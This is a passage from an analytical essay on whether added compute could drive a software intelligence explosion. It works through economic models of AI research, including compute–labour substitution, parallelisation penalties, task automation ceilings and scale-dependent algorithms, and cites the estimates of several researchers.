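A team could also spend its tokens on many separate attempts instead of one long one. McFadyen and colleagues found that this worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model builds up work in a persistent environment, such as a set of files. Much AI research is closer to the second kind. Yudkowsky's human example of the same difficulty is Kasparov's 1999 internet game against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its members could have alone, but Kasparov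 still won. He had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the result weaker evidence. Yudkowsky also points out that AI systems could copy skills from one to another, which people can't do.

These results probably understate what longer thinking can do, since McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple. But their scoring is generous, because it credits a model with any correct answer it submits, even one it later abandons.

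### Why a runaway needs a loop

With the algorithms fixed, ability depends only on compute. If the time horizon follows the power law that Whitfill and colleagues found, then

growth rate of time horizon = 0.454 × growth rate of training compute

A single delivery of chips raises the growth rate only while the team puts them to use, after which the horizon stays at its new, higher level. If outsiders keep supplying chips so that compute grows exponentially, the horizon also grows exponentially, but takes about 2.2 times as long to double as compute does. In the full model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve too, but only through compute spent on experiments. Halving the growth rate of compute in this model also halves the growth rate of the horizon. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues projected in 2025 that a slowdown in compute would delay models with a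 one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033.

The horizon's growth could keep accelerating if each further increase in compute lengthened the horizon more than the last, but the slight bend in the data suggests that each increase lengthens it less. No experiment on existing models can rule out a sudden jump in ability at some larger scale. Even then, the team would make one larger gain and again have to wait for more chips.

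The other possibility is that compute arrives faster and faster. An outside supplier has no reason to keep accelerating unless the AI's own work brings in more chips, which is the loop in the hardware-feedback reading. If the AI's work improves the algorithms instead, that also creates a loop, but the algorithms are no longer fixed.

Yudkowsky's scenario for an explosion from added compute starts with an AI that can already improve itself, though too weakly to keep going. A group excited by the early results then runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. The extra hardware could increase the returns on every improvement the AI makes, perhaps by enough to sustain the process. Yudkowsky saw very little way to estimate how likely this is, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware.

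A feedback loop isn't enough for a fast intelligence explosion, either. In Felten's equation, the machine's intelligence determines how fast its intelligence grows, but the result is only T log T growth.

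## Compute for experiments

AI researchers mostly find out which ideas for better algorithms work by running experiments. The research-input reading depends partly on whether a shortage of experiments is holding AI research back. Extra chips should speed researchers up a great deal if they have more good ideas than they can test, but much less if they are short of ideas worth testing.

If the team of ten keeps 500 of its original 1,000 chips for experiments, and a typical experiment uses 50 chips for a week, the team can finish ten experiments a week. With ten times the chips, it could finish a hundred, or ten that are each ten times as large. But to run a hundred a week, the team would also have to design them, fix a lot of bugs, and interpret all the results.

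### A formula with two inputs

Economists have a standard formula for output that needs two inputs, and Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [a·K<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)·L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute, and *L* is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. All three equal 1 at the start. The constant *a* is roughly the percentage by which the pace rises at that point if compute rises by 1%. The exponent ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so when ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and a shortage of either input limits how much the other can raise the pace.

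If *a* = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, σ is about 0.83. If labour then grows without limit while compute stays fixed, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero and the pace rises towards a ceiling of 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32. Sceptics use this ceiling to argue that AI researchers could not cause an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

But with *a* at 0.5, the formula treats compute and labour identically. Unlimited compute with fixed labour also raises the pace at most 32-fold, so the argument against a labour-driven explosion applies equally to a compute-driven one. More realistic increases in compute raise the pace much less. For ten times the compute, K<sup>ρ</sup> is 0.631, its average with 1 is 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives a 2.8-fold increase in pace. A hundred times the compute gives about a 6-fold increase.

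The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ, with *a* held at 0.5 and labour fixed. The last column uses ten times today's pace as the yardstick.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the compute | Pace with 100 times | Ceiling | Compute needed for ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 100 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 | 200 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 810 times |
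| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | impossible |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | impossible |

If new chips increase compute tenfold, the value of ρ matters little. Values between −0.4 and 0 all give a pace between 2.4 and 3.2 times the original. The differences become large only when compute grows a hundredfold or more.

The value of *a* matters much more at first. If experiments are already the main limit (*a* = 0.9) and ρ stays at −0.2, ten times the compute makes research 7.5 times as fast, while unlimited labour makes it only 1.7 times as fast. If ideas are the main limit (*a* = 0.1), ten times the compute makes research only 21% faster.

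Spending gives a rough idea of *a*. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company that divides its budget as well as possible spends on each input in proportion to its effect on output. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute made up the other two thirds, *a* would be 0.67, and ten times the compute would make research about four times as fast. This is only an illustration, because the estimate includes final training runs as well as experiments, and companies may not divide their budgets well.

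The formula also leaves out the time spent waiting for results. Extra chips let a team run more experiments at once, but the team still has to wait for one result before starting an experiment that depends on it. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more, and nobody has direct evidence of how much such delays could limit progress.

### Epoch AI's objection and Davidson's replies

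Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argued for complementarity in a passage that Davidson quotes. If experiments and insight are complements, an acceleration driven by software can last only until compute becomes the bottleneck. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, but thought that evidence from the rest of the economy should inform expectations. It cited a 2014 study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI thought that even this value would make an explosion die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

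A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of roughly six times today's pace. Davidson offered this ceiling as a reconstruction of Epoch AI's tenfold figure, but was not sure how Epoch had reached it. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best one instead of its median one, and the median guess was six times.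 Eight guesses are weak evidence, but an effect near that size would be important.

Better researchers could also get more out of each experiment by choosing more promising ideas, designing more informative tests, and stopping failures early. A washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent, so a figure from manufacturing could easily exaggerate the bottleneck in AI. *TasteVal* gives this reply some support, since a model that reasoned for longer chose and interpreted experiments better.

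Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a team doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, it can train twice as many models of the same ability on the same chips. The team can then run more experiments without more compute, which undermines the original argument.

A sceptic can answer that progress depends on the number of *near-frontier* experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms do not increase that number if the developer uses them to train more capable models with the same compute, because an experiment that takes 1% of the developer's chips still takes 1%. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total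 supply of AI compute. If such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

Davidson gives most weight to the reply that AI can improve by several routes, and only one of them has to remain available. Researchers might extrapolate from small tests, design much better tests, generate useful training data, or write better software around a finished model. The formula describes a process in which the scarcest input limits everything else. If researchers can switch to a method that needs less compute, the limit is weaker than it looks.

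Davidson also doubts that a company's algorithms would improve no more than six times as fast if trillions of superhuman researchers joined it tomorrow. He considers any ceiling on this speedup below 10 implausible, is somewhat doubtful of ceilings below 30, and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In 2025, he tentatively estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

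These are good reasons to think that clever labour can make up for scarce compute, but they don't show the reverse. A team with the same ten people and new chips used only for experiments would need the extra compute to make up for scarce labour. There are some examples of this. A program can test thousands of variations on a design with little human thought, and evolution produced brains without any researchers. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, so brute-force search may need far more compute than any delivery of chips could supply.

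### A formula stretched too far

The formula gives strange results when an input changes by many orders of magnitude. According to figures in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, which is roughly 5.5 million-fold over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. Suppose experiment compute grew as much, the number of researchers grew a hundredfold, and *a* was 0.5 in 2023.

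With ρ at −0.2, doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by about 40% in 2023, but by only 7% in 2012 because compute was so scarce then. With ρ at −0.4, the 2012 gain falls below 1%, so hiring another researcher would have been almost pointless at a time when small groups were making important advances.

The ceiling is just as arbitrary, because it is a multiple of the pace on whatever start date someone chooses. Someone who set *a* to 0.5 in 2012 would have concluded that no amount of compute could make that year's researchers more than 32 times as fast. Someone who did the same in 2023 would have put the ceiling at 32 times a much faster pace. But the two inputs can't have been equally important at both dates if their ratio changed so much while ρ stayed the same.

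AI companies' spending also fits the formula poorly. When σ is below 1, companies should spend a smaller share of their money on an input as it gets cheaper. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, yet AI companies have spent a growing share of their research budgets on it.

One way to defend the idea of a compute bottleneck is to count near-frontier experiments instead of chips. Training runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of these experiments has changed much less than the number of chips, and the formula no longer has to cover a range of millions. Each experiment has also become more expensive, which would explain why companies spend more on compute. But this defense works only if researchers need larger experiments as their models grow.

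### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure σ for AI research itself. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year, but the years listed for the four companies add up to only 25.

Their method relies on changes in prices. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of chips. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. If companies keep their costs as low as possible, then

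ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

With a σ of 2, for example, companies would use four times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. Their main version uses total research compute and gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour replace each other easily. The other version uses the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and labour can't replace each other at all.

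The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they seem to have been switching to a good substitute, but if experiments were getting more expensive, they seem to have been paying more for something they couldn't do without.

In the first estimate, with *a* at 0.5 and σ at 2.58, ten times the compute makes research 4.6 times as fast, and 25 times the compute makes it ten times as fast. If σ is zero, however, extra experiments do not speed up research unless labour grows too. Ten times the compute would then make research ten times as fast only if the new chips also supplied ten times the research labour. If the team also used the new chips to make its largest training run ten times bigger, it could run no more near-frontier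 experiments than before.

The second estimate, a σ of zero, implies that compute is necessary but not that it is sufficient, so it does not prove that compute is the bottleneck.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. They took this ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year implies a ratio of nine to one, though the two sources may define training differently. Both results could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time. A constant error in the ratio would not affect them, because the constant in the equation would absorb it.

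The assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is the same for every company and every year. The estimate of σ then depends entirely on headcounts, prices and the size of training runs, with no independent information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

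The other data are also patchy. The headcounts include operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu could work out wages from published accounts only for DeepMind and, for three years, OpenAI. They estimated other wages from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites, and partly guessed which chips each company used.

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran, and most of the checks support this. Using data from DeepMind alone, for instance, they got σ estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated compute prices another way, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, though close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance. This matters because their model makes a software-driven explosion plausible when σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, the model allows an explosion only if ideas become easier to find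 so quickly that human researchers could start one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They do give one reason to distrust the first version. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. That suggests the size of training runs matters somehow, but it doesn't show that the second version is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

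### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Some important improvements help small and large models by different factors, so small experiments are not always a safe guide. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues examine an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period to see how much each contributed.

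At small scale, the innovations tested together made training only 7.9 times as efficient as it was with the LSTM, the standard network design before the transformer. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so the innovations partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for improvements that the experiments couldn't test, such as better training data, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

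Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimate that switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7, because the older rule for dividing compute between the two became less accurate as models grew. With smaller innovations included, the total reduction was about 3,360-fold. These two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically.

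The extrapolation is very long. The models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the multipliers considerably. A 6.5-fold gap also remains between the 3,360 and the earlier 22,000. Better data might explain part of this gap, and Epoch AI has suggested that it could even account for most software progress. Still, the measured difference between the two designs is large, and it grows in the direction that supports the argument.

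Scale-dependent algorithms strengthen the case for compute, because extra compute makes some existing algorithms more valuable even if nobody discovers anything new. Suppose a developer adopts a modern transformer and then only trains larger versions of it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of what looks like steady progress in software may therefore be a delayed benefit of more chips.

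This also weakens one of Davidson's replies. He argued that a shortage of near-frontier experiments can't be a serious bottleneck, because algorithmic progress continued while such experiments became scarcer. But if much of the measured progress came from running a few old ideas at larger scale, that progress could have continued even while the discovery of new ideas slowed.

The other way concerns discovery. A new training method could have an efficiency, relative to the old one, that doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If it is half as efficient as the old method in the largest test the team can run, it is a quarter as efficient in a test a tenth of that size and an eighth as efficient in a test a hundredth of that size. A team that keeps only the methods that win its tests would discard it, even though it would match the old method at ten times the size of the largest test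 and be four times as efficient at a thousand times.

With ten times the chips, the team could run the break-even test. A careful team might not need to, because the three failures already show the trend, but it would still have to assume that the trend continues. Results from a real experiment would also be noisier than these.

Researchers disagree about how often such large tests have been necessary. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, concluded from a literature review and some small tests that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. That seems too strong, because the biggest of those advances began as small experiments, although larger ones may later have helped shape the versions used today. Still, the full value of an idea that starts small may appear only at scale. Researchers need to know whether they could have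 recognised that value from small tests, and a list of past successes doesn't show how many good ideas they discarded.

In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from November, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss what this means for automated AI researchers with small experiment budgets. They count the transformer and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, among the breakthroughs that help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the benefit of mixture of experts as a factor of two at every scale, so it is open to dispute which algorithms depend on scale.

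Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependent algorithms could support arguments for or against a software-driven intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of one's model. Past progress depended on rising compute, which counts against such an explosion, but researchers who could rely on bigger machines may also have missed many improvements that work at small scale. The implication is clearer for a team that receives more chips, because scale-dependent algorithms make those chips more useful.

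### What would settle it

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as "mixed". Relying on Whitfill and Wu, they say that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they do not know whether experiments do. Small tests may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better research might improve the extrapolation. Researchers might also find improvements that need no experiments.

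In a note on the work of Cunningham and colleagues, METR (2026) lists a shortage of experiments among several reasons why an acceleration might not last, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. That seems fair. The evidence on scale-dependent algorithms makes a compute bottleneck more plausible than it would seem from Davidson's replies alone, but nobody has measured how strong it is at a leading company.

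To measure it, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so if AI agents did the labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would be guesses, and Cunningham and colleagues already find it hard to interpret the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. Still, the first two answers would give a rough value for *a*, which matters more than the exact value of σ when predicting the effect of a tenfold increase in chips.

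## Compute for running AI researchers

The team can also use its new chips to run more AI researchers. If its 200 agents run on the 500 chips that it doesn't use for experiments, ten times as many chips could run 2,000 agents. A leading company could run far more. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

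The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert-level research skills would need about as much compute to run as today's systems. It follows the method of Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which counts digital workers only for tasks that AI can already do. Twenty million agents that can each do half of a researcher's job would get much less research done than twenty million researchers, and the size of the gap depends on who does the other half.

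### Ten workers or one fast one

A team can use inference compute to run more copies of an agent, run each copy faster, or let each copy think for longer. Running more copies is easiest. Making each copy faster is harder, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. Spreading the model over more chips helps up to a point, but ten times the chips won't make one agent write ten times as fast. Longer thinking improves the work, though with an old model the gains tend to level off.

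Suppose a project has ten steps that each take one day at normal speed, and each step needs the result of the one before. A researcher who works ten times as fast finishes in one day. Ten researchers who work at normal speed still need ten days, because only one of them can work at a time. They would finish in one day only if the steps were independent.

Economists allow for this with an exponent, λ (lambda):

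pace of progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>λ</sup>

If λ is 1, ten times the labour makes progress ten times as fast. If λ is below 1, some of the extra labour is wasted, often because researchers duplicate one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, which makes progress 5.6 times as fast. With a λ of 0.4, progress is only 2.5 times as fast. The discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) gives 0.4 as about the harshest penalty its author had heard of, apparently from studies of software engineering.

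Chan and colleagues use a much higher λ of 1.40, an average of estimates for three fields of AI research. Taken literally, it means ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. That seems too high, probably because the estimated effect of researchers includes some of the effect of rising compute.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to using any constant λ, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell thinks a project can absorb only so much labour at any moment, and that raising this limit takes "parallelization technology", such as Anthropic's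 software for coordinating teams of agents.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for a similar case, in which researchers share out the work that is easiest to divide and then mostly wait for experiments. In this formula, the speed of progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, so increasing their number from 200 to 2,000 makes progress only 43% faster.

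AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways. A new copy starts with everything the original has learned, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies also tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. To measure the problem, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and comparing how far they get in a fixed time. That would come close to measuring λ for a team with thousands of new chips.

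Estimates of how much more AI researchers would speed up progress are mostly guesses for now. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* imagines a company with a normal AI company's total compute but a fiftieth of its time, a fifth of its staff, and none of its above-median researchers. The post argues that anyone who expects this company to achieve very little should expect the opposite changes to help a great deal. Its best guess is that 50 times as many researchers, all world-class and 50 times as fast, would speed up progress about 20-fold. They would supply 2,500 times the labour, so even this dramatic acceleration is far smaller than the increase in labour. Part of the reason is that these researchers would have no more compute for experiments than before.

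### What the people do to the total

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks.

AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. The team has *L* people and an amount of AI labour *X*, measured in researchers' worth of work on the tasks that AI can do. If *r(i)* is the amount of work that goes into task *i*, total research output is

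R = [∫ r(i)<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> di]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

where the integral adds up all the tasks. This extends the earlier formula for compute and labour to many inputs. Here σ measures how well work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli assumes that it is below 1, so a task that gets too little work holds back the rest.

Now suppose that compute is unlimited. Work on the automated tasks grows without limit, and because the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, those tasks add nothing to the integral. All the people move to the remaining tasks, which make up 1 − α of the total, so each of these tasks gets L/(1 − α). The integral is then

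(1 − α) × [L/(1 − α)]<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>

Raising this to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives the most research the team can do:

ceiling = L(1 − α)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>

With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the exponent is about −2.56. If AI can do 26% of the tasks, a team with unlimited compute can do at most 2.2 times as much research as its people could do alone. The limit rises to 5.9 times if AI can do 50% of the tasks, and to about 370 times if it can do 90%.

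The table shows the model's results for the team of ten, assuming each agent does as much as one person on the tasks it can do. Output is relative to that of ten people without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | Output with 200 agents | Output with 2,000 agents | Gain from ten times the agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 2.08 | 2.14 | 3% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 18% | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 104 | 5.2-fold | 370 |
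| 0.99 | 21 | 200 | 9.5-fold | 134,000 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, the original 200 agents already bring the team close to its ceiling, and unlimited compute would add only another 24%. If AI can do 90% of them, ten times as many agents would increase output about fivefold before the discount for parallel work. After that discount, with a λ of 0.75, progress would be 3.4 times as fast as with 200 agents. Unlimited compute would make it 8.8 times as fast, slightly less than the tenfold speed-up used as the benchmark for an explosion.

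These values of α are only illustrations. Anthropic has reported that AI does 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, but no company's figure measures α directly. Tadepalli notes that nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, let alone a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic sorted its own work into 378 categories but published only the overall shares. According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, another problem is that having AI changes the work a company chooses to do. If agents run thousands of checks that nobody would have bothered with before, AI's share of the work rises, but people have just as much left to do.

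Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks either. The 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the whole economy, and Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83. For an α of 0.9, this range puts the ceiling between 10 and about 760,000 times human output. If σ were 0, ten times the agents would add nothing to the team's output in that row of the table. So the 370 is not a credible forecast. Knowing which quantities matter is more useful, and *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* identifies much the same ones: the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

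### When compute is too thin

The last two rows of the table show the opposite problem, too few agents to benefit much from further automation. Automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% raises the ceiling several hundredfold, but a team with 200 agents gets only about 5% more research done. Two hundred agents and ten people can do the work of at most 210 researchers, whichever tasks they take on. To put agents on the newly automated tasks, the team has to take them off others.

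When compute is scarce enough, some people should go back to tasks that AI can do. In Tadepalli's model, this happens when an automated task gets less work than a task reserved for people. With 99% of tasks automated and 200 agents, the team has passed that point, so it gains nothing from automating more tasks until it has more AI labour.

Extra compute therefore helps most when AI can do nearly all the tasks and the team has too few agents to do them. The same number of extra chips could barely change one team's output and increase another's nearly tenfold. A small gain from extra compute today doesn't imply that the gain will be equally small after further automation.

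### Getting around the bottleneck

People will move to whatever work AI can't do, but this won't raise the ceiling because the formula already assumes it. If they kept dividing their time evenly among all the tasks, the ceiling at an α of 0.5 would be about 3.0 times human output instead of 5.9. The formula also assumes that everyone who moves is equally good at the remaining work, so a team of excellent programmers with poor judgement about experiments would gain less.

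Judgement seems likely to be part of the remaining work. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics often expected generating research ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two interviewees thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many of both. Running more agents would add to the number of ideas that need judging. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a small pilot in which AI produced material faster than the team could evaluate it together, and private sessions with AI made it harder for the researchers to understand one another's work.

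A stronger reply is that a team can skip or redesign some of these tasks. For example, it might test all twenty ideas instead of asking a person to choose the best one. This amounts to a higher σ, and if σ is 1 or more, the ceiling disappears. But the extra tests also need chips.

Redesigning research also takes time. One commenter on *Slow corporations* calculated that the company with very little time and staff would have 625,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per researcher, and doubted that it would know what to do with them. Its methods would have been developed for many more researchers per chip. A company that had always been short of people would have automated more of its testing and found ways to finish large training runs sooner. A team that receives 9,000 chips in three weeks also starts with methods made for fewer chips per researcher, although it may adapt over the following months.

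Automation also keeps advancing. Tadepalli estimates that each time AI's time horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. With a σ of 0.61, each doubling raises the ceiling roughly tenfold. The estimate relies on how human working hours are spread across long tasks, and only 15 of the tasks behind it took people more than four hours. It also relies on the assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, although models still fail at some.

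Extra compute could help automate more tasks if the team used it to train a larger model instead of running more copies of the old one. If Whitfill and colleagues' slope holds, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. By Tadepalli's estimate, the share of tasks that only people can do would then fall from 50% to about 13%, and the ceiling would rise from 5.9 to about 200 times human output. For a team whose agents can do only half of the tasks, this looks much better than an 18% gain from more copies. But the calculation combines two uncertain estimates, training could take months, and each copy of the larger model would need more compute to run.

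Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people, so it does not cover full automation. If an AI chooses research directions better than any human, the model also treats it only as more efficient at that task. If such judgement lets a team reach results that no number of ordinary researchers would find, the model underestimates what AI labour can do.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note published by METR, Kwa (2026) calculates what this would mean for research as a whole, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, research output rises 2.8-fold (the square root of eight).

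Other values of σ give nearly the same answer:

| σ between coding and other work | Speed of coding per hour | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If coding and other work are strong complements, researchers soon have enough code and spend most of their time on other work. To produce eight times the code in the little time left, they must code 23 times as fast, and the hours they save go into the rest of their research. If code is a good substitute for other work, they spend more time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase in code. The results are so close together partly by coincidence, because the effect of σ almost cancels out when code output rises by about 7.4 times.

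Kwa's formula has the same ceiling as Tadepalli's, except that α is replaced by the share of time researchers used to spend coding. If σ is 0.61, infinitely fast coding would raise research output to 5.9 times its level without AI. The calculation implies that Anthropic's researchers have already reached about half that level.

The eightfold increase is also some evidence about σ. If coding and other work were perfect complements, researchers would never want more than twice as much code, however fast they could write it. Kwa thinks they code less than 23 times as fast as before and still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which implies that σ is above 0.5. If σ were also above 0.5 for Tadepalli's tasks, the ceiling at an α of 0.9 would be at least 100 times human output. But coding and "everything else" are very broad categories, and a person may find it much harder to work around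 a shortage within one of them.

This depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as long for the same function, and AI speeds up important code less than routine code, Kwa's estimate of the gain drops to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Researchers may also be producing code of little value because it is now so easy, for example to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree with it. Anthropic's models also improved over the period, so the gain doesn't show what more compute would have achieved with the same agents.

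Progress also depends on experiments, so Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to the speed of research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Ten times the compute would make progress 2.8 times as fast, even if the researchers worked no faster.

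## When extra compute gives a burst, steady growth or a runaway

The gains worked out so far, such as research going perhaps three or four times as fast with ten times the compute, apply when the new chips start work. The pace will then change. Better software speeds up progress by letting the same chips run more AI researchers, but progress slows as the easy improvements run out. With a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect outweighs the second.

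The two effects are easier to compare if we assume that AI can do every research task. Compute is then most likely to start a runaway, because there is no ceiling set by tasks that only people can do.

### Counting papers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a hypothetical AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of its software, so the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four copies need four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress slows even though the number of copies keeps growing.

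Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first doubling still takes two months, but each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Eth and Davidson keep the hardware fixed, but their example also shows what adding chips would do. If the AI starts with ten times the hardware, every doubling is ten times as fast, but progress still slows in the fading case. The first six doublings there take about four months instead of nearly three and a half years, and the seventh takes longer than the first did on the original hardware. In the runaway case, the eight months shrink to about 24 days.

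### The growth model

Economists describe the same two effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for whole economies:

dA/dt = δ·R<sup>λ</sup>·A<sup>1−β</sup>

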